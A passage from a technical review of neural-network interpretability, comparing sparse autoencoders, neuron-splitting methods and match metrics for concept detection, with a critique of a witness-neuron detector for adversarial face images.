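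SCOUT's latents also describe the templates incompletely. The similarity between a template and its reconstruction averages 0.77 to 0.83 depending on the network, which leaves 31% to 41% of the template's squared length unexplained. FaceMINT's comparable autoencoders reach almost exactly 1, but with 200 to 400 active latents per face. *SCOUT* accepts this loss to keep a compact dictionary for finding concepts. Its edits start from the original template, so they preserve the unexplained part. Stevens and colleagues do the same by adding the reconstruction error back after each edit. But the latents may still miss some of the template's information about eyeglasses.

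### Eyeglasses that the eyeglasses latent misses

The 80% rule measures how many of a latent's strongest photographs show glasses, but not how many photographs with glasses leave the latent inactive. The training collection has about 17 million templates. If glasses are as common there as in CelebA (6.5%), about 1.1 million of the photographs show them. A latent could be inactive for 99% of those and still meet the 80% rule.

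The selectivity score gives some protection, because it drops when the latent is inactive for photographs with glasses. But it covers only the 1,024 photographs that CLIP rates highest, and probably few of those show rimless lenses or half-hidden frames.

FaceMINT's latents seem to have this problem. Rot and colleagues chose latents that were active for between 0.001% and 0.1% of the photographs, because more active ones rarely had a recognisable theme. At the rate glasses occur in CelebA, an eyeglasses latent in that range would miss more than 98% of the faces with glasses. The editing experiment couldn't reveal this because its 16 photographs evidently all activated the latent.

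One possible cause is absorption, in which a narrow latent takes over some of a broader latent's cases. Suppose a face with sunglasses contains two features at right angles, one for eyewear in general and one for dark lenses. Using a latent for each would incur a sparsity penalty of 2, while a single sunglasses latent pointing between them would incur 1.41. In an autoencoder that limits the number of active latents, the single latent also takes up one of the allowed slots instead of two. The autoencoder therefore does better if the general latent switches off whenever the sunglasses latent is on. The "eyeglasses latent" then responds to eyeglasses except sunglasses, and the photographs that activate it most strongly would not show the exception.

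Latents may also specialise in individuals. Many of FaceMINT's least active latents responded to a single person, and the researchers excluded these. Of the 256 photographs that most activated the "eyeglasses" latent, 26 showed the same person, compared with 106 for the "dark hair" latent. Since face networks learn to tell people apart, an autoencoder trained on their templates may well learn latents for individual people before it learns latents for attributes.

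Relying on CLIP is a separate weakness, because CLIP picks the example photographs, checks the photographs that activate the latent most strongly, and scores the edited faces. Changing the prompts guards against odd wording, but not against confusions that CLIP makes regardless of wording. This is probably a minor problem for eyeglasses and a more serious one for "East Asian". Human judges, or CelebA's labels for the attributes it covers, would provide an independent check.

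### Different runs and false discoveries

Training an autoencoder twice on the same data can give different latents, because each run starts from random numbers. In *DUNE*, Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues (2026) trained several kinds of autoencoder three times on the activations of DINOv2 and matched the directions between each pair of runs. The most consistent kind, designed for stability, reached an average similarity of 86.85%, and the others did worse. An eyeglasses latent that appears in one run but not the next is hard to call a discovery about the face network.

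No comparable figures exist for *SCOUT*, which used one autoencoder for each face network. Somewhat reassuringly, it found a baldness latent in all four networks. For editing, it is enough that one of the several latents that might represent baldness recurs, but a one-to-one match would require much more.

A large dictionary also invites false discoveries, since among thousands of latents a few will correlate with almost anything by luck. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, borrowed a remedy from statistics. For each latent, he generated an artificial copy, called a knockoff, which has the same correlations with the other latents but adds no information about the label. He then predicted the label from the latents and their knockoffs together, and calculated

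$$W_j = |\beta_j| - |\tilde{\beta}_j|,$$

the difference between the weight of latent $j$ and the weight of its knockoff. A useless latent is as likely to lose to its knockoff as to beat it, so the number of clear losses gives an estimate of how many wins are due to luck.

Enkhbayar tested the 512 most active latents from one layer of Pythia-70M, a small language model, on whether movie reviews were positive or negative. With the expected share of false discoveries limited to 10%, 129 latents passed. He concludes that the other 75% are noise or spurious correlations, which goes too far. A latent that responds to people's names is useless for judging a review but may still be a good latent, and the test can also reject a latent that repeats information from others. The guaranteed limit on false discoveries also assumes that the latents' values follow bell curves, which fit poorly because the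 values are often exactly zero.

Chance is a minor threat to SCOUT's search, since with 1,024 photographs in each group, even the best of 8,192 latents would hardly ever reach a selectivity above 0.1 by luck. A latent for something correlated with wearing glasses, such as age, could score much higher. A knockoff test would help distinguish it from a latent for glasses only if the latents for those other attributes were among the ones tested.

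### Splitting a neuron into parts that add up

Two recent methods start from the existing units and divide them. DUNE, the method of Bağcı and colleagues, relies on the idea that a neuron with two meanings should receive its input from different places for each. It collects the picture regions that activate a neuron most and calculates how much each unit in the previous layer contributed:

$$c = W_u \odot q.$$

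Here $q$ is the vector of activations from the previous layer, $W_u$ is the vector of the neuron's weights, and $\odot$ multiplies them entry by entry. A clustering program groups regions with similar contributions, and each group becomes a new subunit. If an input matters much more to one group than to the others, that group's subunit gets the input's whole weight. Otherwise the subunits share the weight equally.

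Suppose a neuron receives input from detectors for spectacle frames (weight 2), scarves (weight 2) and faces (weight 1), and subtracts 1. For a face with glasses, its activation is $2 + 1 - 1 = 2$. DUNE would give the frames input to one subunit and the scarf input to the other, and split the face input and the subtraction equally between them. The glasses subunit then outputs $2 + 0.5 - 0.5 = 2$ and the scarf subunit outputs $0.5 - 0.5 = 0$. For a face with a scarf, the two outputs swap. In both cases the outputs add up to the original activation, so the rest of the network receives the same input as before.

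Bağcı and colleagues compared DUNE with autoencoders on the final layer of a DINOv2 model, using up to eight times as many units as the original layer. The coherence score measures how similar the pictures that most strongly activate a unit are to each other. The prediction score measures how well one description predicts a unit's activation on all pictures, including those that activate it weakly.

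| Units | Coherence | Prediction | Accuracy of the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original neurons | 36.2 | 10.5 | 84.3% |
| TopK sparse autoencoder | 47.6 | 26.7 | 82.2% |
| Archetypal sparse autoencoder | 51.6 | 33.0 | 81.3% |
| Matching Pursuit sparse autoencoder | 56.9 | 31.8 | 82.9% |
| DUNE | 64.9 | 34.1 | 84.3% |

The unchanged accuracy is a practical advantage, but it isn't evidence that the subunits mean anything, because any division of the weights, even a random one, would add up to the original. The evidence for meaning is in the other two columns, where DUNE clearly outscores the original neurons, though its lead over the best autoencoder in the prediction score is small. DUNE was also more consistent between runs, at 91.66%, but it has no random starting point, so less variation is expected.

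DUNE divides each neuron separately, so ten neurons that respond to glasses could produce ten glasses subunits, as Bağcı and colleagues acknowledge. It also cannot combine an attribute that many neurons each encode weakly, such as gender in Parde and colleagues' face template. The strongest activations of any one unit there would hardly separate into male and female groups, so DUNE would have nothing to split.

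### Birds, cars and shared features

*MonoQPM* (Norrenbrock, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) splits the features of a classifier with an unusually simple last layer. Each class, such as a species of bird, depends on at most five equally weighted features, and many classes share each feature. The researchers argue that this design rules out superposition in the final features. These features still respond to unrelated things, which supports the distinction between superposition and polysemantic neurons.

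For each feature, the method takes the training pictures from the classes that use it and records what fraction of each earlier channel is active in each picture. It compresses each picture's record to a single number, chosen to separate the classes, and fits several bell curves to the numbers. It uses a statistical criterion that penalises extra curves to choose how many concepts the feature contains. It then keeps, for each class, only the concepts that the class's pictures show.

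To test splitting where the right answer was known, Norrenbrock and colleagues trained classifiers on 200 kinds of bird and 196 kinds of car. Many features served both birds and cars before splitting, but afterward no concept combined the two in any of the three convolutional architectures they report, although the method had no information about which classes were birds. The problem was easy, however, since a simple baseline that divided each feature's classes into two groups by similarity scored 0.93 out of 1 for separating birds from cars in one architecture, against 0.62 without splitting.

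They also measured whether splitting makes the classifier more useful. Conformal prediction returns a set of possible answers with a guaranteed chance of including the right one, and smaller sets are more informative. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, splitting reduced the sets needed for an 88% guarantee to 66% of their original size. The sets shrink because a feature shared by gulls and sedans no longer adds to the score for sedans when the picture shows a gull. Norrenbrock and colleagues prefer this kind of test to checking whether concepts match human words, since a network may represent black and brown as unrelated even if a person would call both "dark".

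However, detection of the new concepts depends on the network's class scores. To decide which of a feature's concepts is present in a new picture, the method finds the highest-scoring class that uses the feature and activates the concepts assigned to that class. If the network mistakes a gull for a sedan, the sedan's concept becomes active. An attribute witness should respond to what is in the picture, regardless of the class the network predicts.

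### Neurons and learned units judged by people

*Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people find learned units easier to understand than neurons. The 481 participants, recruited online, each saw nine pictures that strongly activated a unit and nine that did not, and had to choose which of two new pictures belonged with the first group. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

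| Experiment | Neurons | Learned units |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| ResNet50, with comparison pictures of similar objects | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| VGG16, with comparison pictures of similar objects | 77.1% | 81.5% |

The researchers added the similar objects because participants could otherwise succeed by noticing, for example, that one group contained monkeys and the other didn't. With that shortcut mostly removed, the learned units' advantage over neurons in ResNet50 grew. Assuming participants guessed whenever they saw no pattern, they recognised one in about 52% of trials with neurons and 70% with learned units. Learned units became easier to recognise in deeper layers, while neurons showed no significant trend.

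Colin and colleagues found these learned units with non-negative matrix factorization, an older technique than sparse autoencoders. For each neuron, they took the 300 pictures that activated it most, used the technique to describe the layer's activations on those pictures with ten directions, and kept the direction that was most often the strongest. This choice favours the learned units somewhat, because it picks out a dominant theme, whereas the neurons were sampled more or less at random. The test also uses only strong activations, so a unit that does well could still respond more weakly to other things.

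The experiments support the claim that directions are easier to recognise than neurons, at least in networks trained on everyday objects. But the learned directions were far from single neurons, averaging 0.40 in ResNet50 and 0.45 in VGG16 on a scale from 0 (spread evenly over the layer) to 1 (a single neuron). A direction spread evenly over about a third of a layer's neurons would get a similar score.

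Other comparisons disagree about how much changing the axes helps. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* finds principal components better than neurons in AlexNet, an early object-recognition network. In the DINOv2 comparison by Bağcı and colleagues, principal components scored lower than neurons on coherence (33.0 against 36.2) but higher on prediction (14.5 against 10.5). In language models, circuits of ordinary neurons can be about as sparse as circuits of latents, so units that are easier to name don't necessarily give a shorter explanation.

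*Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?* (Colin, Oliver and Serre, 2026) uses a harder test for people, in which participants predict where in a new picture a sparse autoencoder's latent will be active. Latents from models trained without labels were consistently harder to predict than those from models trained with labels. Face networks are trained with labels, but only for identity, and nobody has yet tested their latents this way.

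## What measurement would show a match?

Suppose that 650 of 10,000 photographs show someone wearing eyeglasses, and that a neuron fires (its activation exceeds a chosen threshold) on 900 photographs, including 585 of the 650 with eyeglasses. The following table shows these invented numbers.

| | Eyeglasses | No eyeglasses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron fires | 585 | 315 | 900 |
| Neuron stays silent | 65 | 9,035 | 9,100 |
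| Total | 650 | 9,350 | 10,000 |

Whether this unit counts as an eyeglasses neuron depends on which score we calculate from the table. The last column below gives the score of a rule that answers "no" for every photograph.

| Measure | Calculation | Neuron | Always "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall: share of faces with glasses on which the neuron fires | 585 / 650 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Precision: share of firings that are for glasses | 585 / 900 | 0.65 | undefined |
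| Accuracy: share of all answers that are right | (585 + 9,035) / 10,000 | 0.962 | 0.935 |
| Balanced accuracy: average of the accuracies with and without glasses | (585 / 650 + 9,035 / 9,350) / 2 | 0.93 | 0.50 |
| Intersection over union: cases with both glasses and firing, out of those with either | 585 / (585 + 315 + 65) | 0.61 | 0 |

The neuron's sensitivity, measured by recall, is high. Its specificity looks good or bad depending on the measure. The neuron does not fire on 96.6% of faces without glasses, but these outnumber faces with glasses by 14 to one, so the 3.4% on which it does fire account for more than a third of its firings.

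Precision therefore depends on the base rate as well as on the neuron. If recall stays at 90% and the false-alarm rate stays at 3.4% while glasses become more or less common, the neuron's scores change as follows.

| Share of faces with glasses | Precision | Intersection over union | Accuracy | Accuracy of always "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.96 | 0.87 | 93.3% | 50% |
| 6.5% | 0.65 | 0.61 | 96.2% | 93.5% |
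| 1% | 0.21 | 0.21 | 96.6% | 99% |

Accuracy rises as the neuron becomes less useful. Tao and colleagues tested their witness classifiers on sets in which half the pictures had the attribute, as in the top row, so we can learn little from their scores about how often the witnesses would raise false alarms for a rare attribute.

### Published accuracies and base rates

The best eyeglasses neuron that Diniz and Schwartz found was right for 96.1% of CelebA's 19,962 test photographs, so it made about 780 mistakes. *Biased Binary Attribute Classifiers Ignore the Majority Classes* reports that 6.5% of CelebA's training photographs show eyeglasses. If the test photographs have the same share, always answering "no" would make about 1,300 mistakes.

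Accuracy doesn't show how many of those mistakes were missed glasses and how many were false alarms. If all 780 were missed glasses, the neuron's recall would be only 0.40. If all 780 were false alarms, its recall would be 1 and its precision 0.63. The second case is probably closer to the truth, because Diniz and Schwartz fitted the classifier on equal numbers of faces with and without glasses, so the training data didn't favour "no". If the error rate were 3.9% for both groups, recall would be 0.96 and precision 0.63, much like the invented neuron's.

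Base rates also change how the attributes compare. Always guessing the more common answer produces some mistakes, and the last column shows the fraction of them that the best neuron avoids, again using the base rates in the training set.

| Attribute | Share of faces | Always the commoner answer | Best neuron | Mistakes avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male | 41.9% | 58.1% | 96.2% | 91% |
| Lipstick | 47.0% | 53.0% | 89.6% | 78% |
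| Smiling | 48.0% | 52.0% | 83.4% | 65% |
| High cheekbones | 45.2% | 54.8% | 78.8% | 53% |
| Eyeglasses | 6.5% | 93.5% | 96.1% | 40% |

Eyeglasses and gender are equally strong cases for single neurons when judged by accuracy, but eyeglasses come last when judged by mistakes avoided, so accuracies of 96.1% and 96.2% are not equally impressive. The ranking by mistakes avoided understates the case for eyeglasses, because a threshold chosen for an even mix produces many false alarms when glasses are rare. A higher threshold would avoid some of them.

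Averaged over all 40 attributes, the best neurons were 77.4% accurate, which is worse than always giving the answer that was more common in training. Rozsa, Günther and colleagues (2018), in *Facial Attributes*, tested that rule on CelebA's test set and found a mean error of 19.96%, or an accuracy of about 80%. This doesn't make the neurons uninformative, for the same reason as with eyeglasses, but it does make the 77.4% nearly useless as a measure of how well they match attributes.

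Fully trained classifiers can also get high accuracy by defaulting to the more common answer. *Biased Binary Attribute Classifiers Ignore the Majority Classes* examined a network trained on all 40 attributes without correcting for how rare some labels were. About a quarter of the faces have the label "pointy nose", and the network missed more than half of them but did well on faces without the label. The researchers then mapped which parts of the picture its answers depended on. For many attributes, the more common answer depended on a corner of the picture or on no part of it. Giving the rarer cases more weight in training made the answers depend on the face instead.

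### Network Dissection

An early standard for measuring a match used intersection over union, which isn't so easily inflated. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, collected pictures in which people had marked the pixels belonging to more than a thousand concepts, such as lamps, wheels, wood and the colour red. For each channel $k$ they chose a threshold that its activation exceeded at only 0.5% of positions. They enlarged the channel's grid to the size of the picture, and compared the region above the threshold, $M_k(x)$, with the region $L_c(x)$ that people had marked for concept $c$:

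$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}.$$

A channel counted as a detector for the concept if this score exceeded 0.04.

A cut-off of 0.04 is low. If a channel's active regions and the lamps cover equal areas in total, a score of 0.04 means that only 7.7% of the channel's active area is on a lamp. If each covers 0.5% of the pixels, this is about 15 times the overlap expected by chance. The cut-off is low partly because a channel active at 0.5% of positions can't cover a large object. For a concept that fills 5% of the pixels, even a channel active only on that concept would score just 0.10.

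Passing the test therefore shows that a channel is more active on lamps than elsewhere, which is a weak form of sensitivity, but not that a lamp is present whenever the channel is active. Tao and colleagues made this criticism of the method when they added their preservation test. The formula penalises false alarms as well as misses, so the problem is mostly the cut-off. The method also never alters a picture, so it can't distinguish a response to lamps from a response to whatever usually surrounds them.

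Network Dissection included a good control. Bau and colleagues randomly rotated the axes of a 256-channel layer in AlexNet, which preserves all the information but replaces each channel with a mixture of channels. The number of different concepts with a detector fell by 80%. In that layer, at least, the network's own units are easier to name than random directions, unlike the units in the face template that Parde and colleagues studied.

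People also judged the labels for channels they could interpret. In AlexNet's last convolutional layer, they accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of the human ones. In the first layer, they accepted 37% and 82%, because the collection had few words for simple patterns. Bau and colleagues acknowledge that a channel can score well only for concepts somebody has marked.

Later methods mostly dropped the marked pictures. They describe a unit in ordinary words, then have people or another model judge which inputs fit the description, or have a model generate inputs that fit it. These methods don't need a fixed list of concepts, but researchers no longer agreed on how to score a match. Some calculated correlations, others the AUC or the difference between average activations, and many only checked whether the inputs that activated the unit most fitted the description.

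### Testing the measures themselves

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, put 19 of these methods into one framework. Each method starts with two lists with one entry per input. $a_k$ contains the activations of unit $k$, and $c_t$ records whether concept $t$ is present. The method then computes a score $s(a_k, c_t)$ from them. Methods differ in where the concept labels come from, whether they score whole inputs or parts (such as pixels or words), which inputs they use and which formula they apply. By holding the rest fixed, the researchers could compare the formulas.

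They proposed two tests. The missing-labels test deletes half of the concept's labels at random to imitate a description that is too narrow, such as "sunglasses" for a neuron that responds to all eyeglasses. The extra-labels test doubles the number of labels by adding them to random inputs, to imitate one that is too broad, such as "accessories". A good measure's score should fall in both tests. Here is what happens, on average, to the invented eyeglasses neuron's scores.

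| Measure | Correct labels | Half removed | Doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.47 |
| Precision | 0.65 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Accuracy | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.72 |
| Intersection over union | 0.61 | 0.31 | 0.38 |

Recall stays the same when labels are missing, because the neuron still fires on 90% of the faces that keep theirs. Precision rises slightly when there are extra labels, because some false alarms then count as correct by chance. Only intersection over union falls substantially in both cases.

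Oikarinen and colleagues ran the tests on real units in eight settings, including image and language models, and on simulated units that matched a concept perfectly. To pass, a formula's score had to fall by more than 0.001 for over 90% of units in every version of the tests. In a separate experiment, they used units whose concept they knew, mostly in output layers, and measured how reliably each formula ranked the right description above wrong ones (1 is perfect).

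Oikarinen and colleagues treat the neuron's activity as the truth and the description as the prediction, which swaps recall and precision relative to the eyeglasses example. The table follows the example's usage.

| Measure | Units whose score fell: missing labels | Units whose score fell: extra labels | Ranking of known concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall (their "precision") | 46% | 99.8% | 0.80 |
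| Precision (their "recall") | 99% | 0% | 0.67 |
| Accuracy | 24% | 70% | 0.72 |
| Balanced accuracy (their "inverse balanced accuracy") | 64% | 99.5% | 0.81 |
| Intersection over union | 94% | 99.8% | 0.81 |
| Area under the precision–recall curve | 96% | 99.5% | 0.84 |
| Correlation | 99% | 99.9% | 0.88 |

Five of the 18 measures passed: correlation, cosine similarity, the area under the precision–recall curve, intersection over union, and the F1 score, which always ranks descriptions in the same order as intersection over union. One weakness of cosine similarity is that it changes when a constant is added to a neuron's activation.

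The 0% is the most damaging result for current practice, because the measure it belongs to may be the most common one. That measure is the share of a unit's strongest examples that fit the description, and it requires people to label only the few inputs that activate the unit. But "face" fits every photograph that activates an eyeglasses neuron, so it scores at least as well as "eyeglasses". *SCOUT*'s 80% rule for a latent's strongest photographs is a measure of this kind, while its selectivity score amounts to balanced accuracy on another scale. The 80% rule favours broad descriptions and the selectivity score favours narrow ones, so using both is better than using either alone.

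Methods that generate their own examples have the opposite bias. Some of the random inputs they use for comparison may also fit the concept without being labeled, so the labels are incomplete from the start. PRISM is one such method, and its version of the AUC fell for only 53% of units in the missing-labels test. PRISM may therefore give a high score for "indefinite articles" to a neuron that responds to all quantities.

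Most of the failures come from rare concepts. If a neuron perfectly matches an attribute present in one photograph in 1,000, deleting half of its labels lowers accuracy by only 0.0005. For simulated units active on more than 10% of inputs, every measure except the one with 0% passed the extra-labels test. Rare concepts are hardly a special case, since the latents that Rot and colleagues examined in face templates were active for at most 0.1% of the photographs.

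Balanced accuracy doesn't depend on how common glasses are, but for the same reason it can be high despite many errors about rare attributes. Precision and intersection over union fall when there are many such errors, but they also change with the mix of photographs. A match score therefore means little without a description of the photographs used to compute it.

Oikarinen and colleagues present their tests as necessary but not sufficient. A neuron that responds to something that often appears with glasses could still correlate highly with glasses. No formula applied to an ordinary photograph collection can fully rule this out, so researchers need to control the inputs to do so.

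### Declared inputs and a unit of noise

In *Calibrated concept profiles*, Wilam (2026) proposes such control for language models. He studied OpenCoder-1.5B, a model trained on code, which has 147,456 neurons in 24 layers. His concepts are parts of the Python programming language, such as the `for` loop, which repeats a block of code. Code is useful here because a program can determine with certainty whether it contains a loop.

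A generator produces the prompts in three sets. It picks names, nesting, length and neighbouring instructions with the same frequencies that Wilam measured in about 253,000 public Python files.

- Set A contains the concept in its role, for example `for x in range(n):` at the start of a loop.
- Set B contains the same word outside that role, for example in a comment, in a piece of quoted text or as part of a name.
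- Set C is ordinary code, drawn without regard to the concept.

For each neuron $j$, Wilam measures the activation $x_j$ at the word in question. Set C supplies the neuron's usual level $\mu_j$ and usual spread $\sigma_j$ at that kind of position (he distinguishes 20 kinds). The neuron's score is

$$\pi_j = \operatorname*{mean}_{A}\left(\frac{x_j - \mu_j}{\sigma_j}\right) - \operatorname*{mean}_{B}\left(\frac{x_j - \mu_j}{\sigma_j}\right).$$

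A score of 2 means the neuron responds more strongly to the loop than to the word alone, by twice its ordinary spread. The full list of scores is the concept's profile. Three invented neurons illustrate the calculation, each with a single spread for simplicity.

| What the neuron responds to | Average on A | Average on B | Spread on C | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loops | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| The word "for" | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
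| Almost everything | 3 | 1 | 10 | 0.2 |

The difference between A and B measures sensitivity, because the role changes while the word stays the same. Set B also tests specificity, because a neuron that merely responds to the word has the same average on both sets, so its difference is zero. Dividing by the spread on C penalizes neurons that vary with everything else in the code. Tao and colleagues use two separate medians, which can admit a witness that reacts more to the rest of the face than to the nose. A single ratio of a neuron's response to its ordinary variation would expose such a witness.

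The test of specificity is still incomplete. Set B rules out a response to the word "for" alone, but it isn't designed to rule out responses to every other kind of loop, so a neuron that responds to all loops would get a high score for this kind.

To find out how much of a profile is noise, Wilam generates sets A and B twice, with the same basic shapes of loop but different names and surroundings. If the two profiles have cosine similarity $\cos$, the distance between them is

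$$d = \sqrt{2(1 - \cos)},$$

and this distance is the noise unit. A difference between two concepts, or between two stages of training, means something only if it is clearly larger than one unit. The unit is somewhat too small, because both draws use the same eight basic shapes. Wilam therefore calculates error bars by resampling the shapes.

Nine checks on the prompts and the model come before any conclusions. Only the comparisons with shuffled labels and with split sets are pass-or-fail; the others limit what one can conclude.

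| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Do the two draws agree? | Median similarity 0.986 |
| How many prompts make the profile stable? | Median 56 of 720 |
| Does the length of a prompt matter? | For 2.4% of a concept's neurons at the median, but 49% for the `for` loop |
| Does a different mix of surroundings matter? | It moves the profile by a median of 2.34 noise units |
| Are the error bars wide enough? | Yes at the median, but too narrow for 33 of 188 concepts |
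| Do A and B have the same neighbouring instructions? | No: for the eight concepts checked, the largest difference was 0.19 to 0.68, against a limit of 0.15 |
| Does a profile remain after shuffling the A and B labels? | The real one is 10.7 times the chance limit |
| Do two halves of one set produce a profile? | The real one is 12.8 times the chance limit |
| Does the minimum allowed spread matter? | It moves the profile by 0.004 noise units |

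The failure on neighbouring instructions affects Wilam's main example, the `for` loop. When he reweighted set B to match set A more closely, the loop's profile moved by 2.95 noise units, so part of the profile reflects the code that surrounds loops. Separating a concept from its usual context was difficult even with a generator built for the purpose. This sensitivity supports his case for declaring the inputs, since two researchers who chose different mixes of surrounding code would get measurably different profiles from the same neurons.

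### What the profiles show about neurons

Wilam calls the 5% of neurons with the largest scores a concept's carriers. Every concept therefore has 7,373 carriers, however strongly the model represents it, so their existence is not evidence of a match and the evidence has to come from comparisons. The carriers from the two draws overlapped by 28% in a version of the model with random weights and by 84% at the first saved stage of training, so training mostly determines which neurons carry a concept. For 14 of the 16 concepts Wilam could test, removing the carriers also hurt the model's predictions more than removing random sets of neurons of the same size.

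The untrained model's two profiles had a similarity of about 0.71, so the prompts and the network's design alone can produce a figure that looks like good agreement.

The carriers don't neatly match the concept of a `for` loop, because they depend on neither the word alone nor its role alone. Python also uses the word `for` in comprehensions, a compact way of building lists. The carriers for these two roles overlap by about 25%, compared with 5% for random sets and 87% for two draws of the same concept. An indented `for` and an unindented one do the same job, but the model encodes them as different tokens, and their carriers overlap by 49%.

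Carriers aren't reserved for single concepts either. Wilam compared the carriers of 169 concepts, and since each set contains 5% of the neurons, the average neuron must belong to about eight sets. The fixed cut-off determines that average, but not how unevenly the sets overlap. Carriers of the `for` loop are up to five times as common as average among the neurons that carry the most concepts. Concepts that share carriers tend to come from one family of built-in names, such as error types or warnings. The sharing doesn't follow most grammatical divisions, such as the one between statements and expressions.

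Linear probes, a more familiar tool, would not have shown these differences. They are simple classifiers that take a whole layer as input, and Wilam trained them to separate A from B. Their median accuracy was at least 99.8% at every trained stage he examined, which is too high to rank concepts or follow them through training. The large classifiers that predict facial attributes from whole layers may have the same problem for easy attributes such as eyeglasses.

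Wilam tested only one model and one programming language, and he takes no side on whether neurons or learned units are better. Which units count as carriers also depends on how one defines ordinary behaviour. With fewer kinds of position, the carriers' overlap with the original sets fell to between 73% and 87%. His method makes a claim about neurons repeatable but doesn't establish that it is true.

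### A test of witnesses

The same design could show whether Tao and colleagues' witnesses match noses. Set A would contain edited faces with a particular nose, and set B the same faces with a differently shaped nose but the same skin colour, lighting and pasted edges. A neuron that responds to the brightness of the middle of the face would respond about equally to both sets. Set C would contain ordinary portraits, with age, pose, lighting and accessories at stated rates. For eyeglasses, set B could include faces with glasses pushed up onto the head, the one case on which the annotators of CelebA's faces disagreed.

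The number of base photographs matters more than the number of edits, because pasting twenty noses into one face tests the neuron on only one face. If a neuron passes for six of 10 photographs, the 95% interval for its overall pass rate runs from about 26% to 88%. With 200 photographs and the same observed rate, the interval narrows to about 53% to 67%. Wilam's profiles became stable after a median of 56 prompts, which suggests that we don't need a very large set of photographs, though faces may vary more than code.

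Error bars would also change how one reads the results already published. Tao and colleagues' witnesses predicted attributes better than the fc7 layer in all eight comparisons. With 200 test images per dataset, and treating the two classifiers' mistakes as independent, only four of the eight leads exceed two standard errors. On Labeled Faces in the Wild, only the lead for the nose does. (Both classifiers saw the same images, so a paired comparison would probably be more precise, but it requires the individual answers.)

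Researchers would select witnesses using one sample of faces, then score them on a second sample of different people. They would report recall and precision, along with correlation or intersection over union at a stated base rate. For comparison, they would also score a thousand random sets with the same number of channels from each layer as the witness set, witnesses for a meaningless patch of cheek, and witnesses from an untrained copy of VGG-Face.

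The four views predict different results. If small sets match attributes, the nose witnesses should beat the cheek witnesses and nearly all the random sets, and most of them should reappear in the second draw. If single neurons match, the best witness should do almost as well as the whole set. If the network spreads each attribute over many neurons, random sets of the same size should do about as well as the witnesses, and both kinds of set should improve steadily as they grow. If researchers need new units, a few latents from a sparse autoencoder should beat an equal number of neurons on the same faces. The answer may well differ between noses and eyeglasses, or between the middle and the end of the network.

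## Does the network use the neurons that match?

A neuron can track eyeglasses perfectly without affecting the name that a face network returns. If every later layer gave its activation a weight of zero, the neuron could still pass any test of sensitivity and specificity, but deleting it would change nothing. Tao and colleagues built their detector on the assumption that VGG-Face uses its witnesses for genuine photographs but relies on other neurons, which nobody can interpret, when an altered photograph fools it.

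### Strengthening the witnesses and weakening the rest

The detector runs each photograph through VGG-Face and through a copy that changes the activations layer by layer, without any retraining. If the two networks return different names, the detector flags the photograph as adversarial, meaning that somebody has altered it to fool the network.

Suppose that a neuron is not a witness and that its activation $v$ is larger than $\mu$, the mean activation of the witnesses in its layer. The copy reduces it to

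$$v' = e^{-\frac{v-\mu}{\alpha\sigma}} \cdot v,$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the witnesses' activations and $\alpha$ is 100. The copy enlarges every witness to

$$v' = \epsilon v + \left(1 - e^{-\frac{v-\min}{\beta\sigma}}\right) v,$$

where $\epsilon$ is 1.15 and $\beta$ is 60. The paper doesn't define $\min$, but it is presumably the smallest activation among the witnesses. Tao and colleagues chose $\epsilon$ and $\beta$ using 100 genuine photographs.

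At these settings, both changes are small. A non-witness neuron whose activation is three standard deviations above the mean loses 3% of that activation, and it would lose half only at 69 standard deviations. A witness neuron's activation grows by 20% when it is three standard deviations above the minimum.

A third change, which may matter more, is that in the pooling layers the copy trims the edges of every non-witness channel and stretches what remains back to the original size. In pool3, for example, it cuts a 28 by 28 grid to 24 by 24 and then enlarges it. At most 15 of the 256 channels in that layer are witnesses, so the copy in effect zooms in slightly on nearly everything the network has extracted from the photograph.

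### The detector's record

Tao and colleagues tested seven kinds of altered image in twelve settings, with several versions of the detector. The detection rates in the table are averages over the twelve settings. Feature squeezing is an older detector that compares the network's answers to a picture before and after simplifying its colours and smoothing it.

| Version | Altered images detected | False alarms on genuine photographs |
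|---|---|---|
| Full detector | 94% | 9.91% |
| Witnesses from the substitution test alone | 95% | 20.41% |
| Witnesses from the preservation test alone | 90% | 30.61% |
| Weakening only (including the zoom) | 89% | 7.87% |
| Strengthening only | 58% | 2.33% |
| Without the left-eye witnesses | 92% | 18.37% |
| Without the right-eye witnesses | 90% | 18.08% |
| Without the nose witnesses | 93% | 27.41% |
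| Without the mouth witnesses | 91% | 20.99% |
| Feature squeezing | 55% | 23.32% |

Weakening alone does nearly as well as the full detector. Since the formula for weakening changes most activations by only a few percent, I expect that much of this performance comes from the zoom, whose effect hardly depends on which few channels are exempt. An easy control would have been to zoom in on every channel, with no witnesses, but the paper doesn't report this.

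In the rows that leave out one attribute, detection hardly falls, which Tao and colleagues present as evidence of robustness. But false alarms roughly double without either eye or the mouth, and almost triple without the nose. When the nose is left out, the copy weakens and zooms the nose witnesses along with the non-witness neurons, and it then disagrees with VGG-Face about more than a quarter of genuine photographs. This is the best evidence in the paper that the network uses its nose witnesses to recognise people.

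It isn't strong evidence, though. Leaving out the nose witnesses also changes $\mu$ and $\sigma$, which changes how the copy treats every other neuron in those layers. Both could shift a lot, since each layer has only a handful of witnesses. Tao and colleagues didn't try leaving out random groups of witnesses of the same size, so it is unclear how much of the increase has to do with noses.

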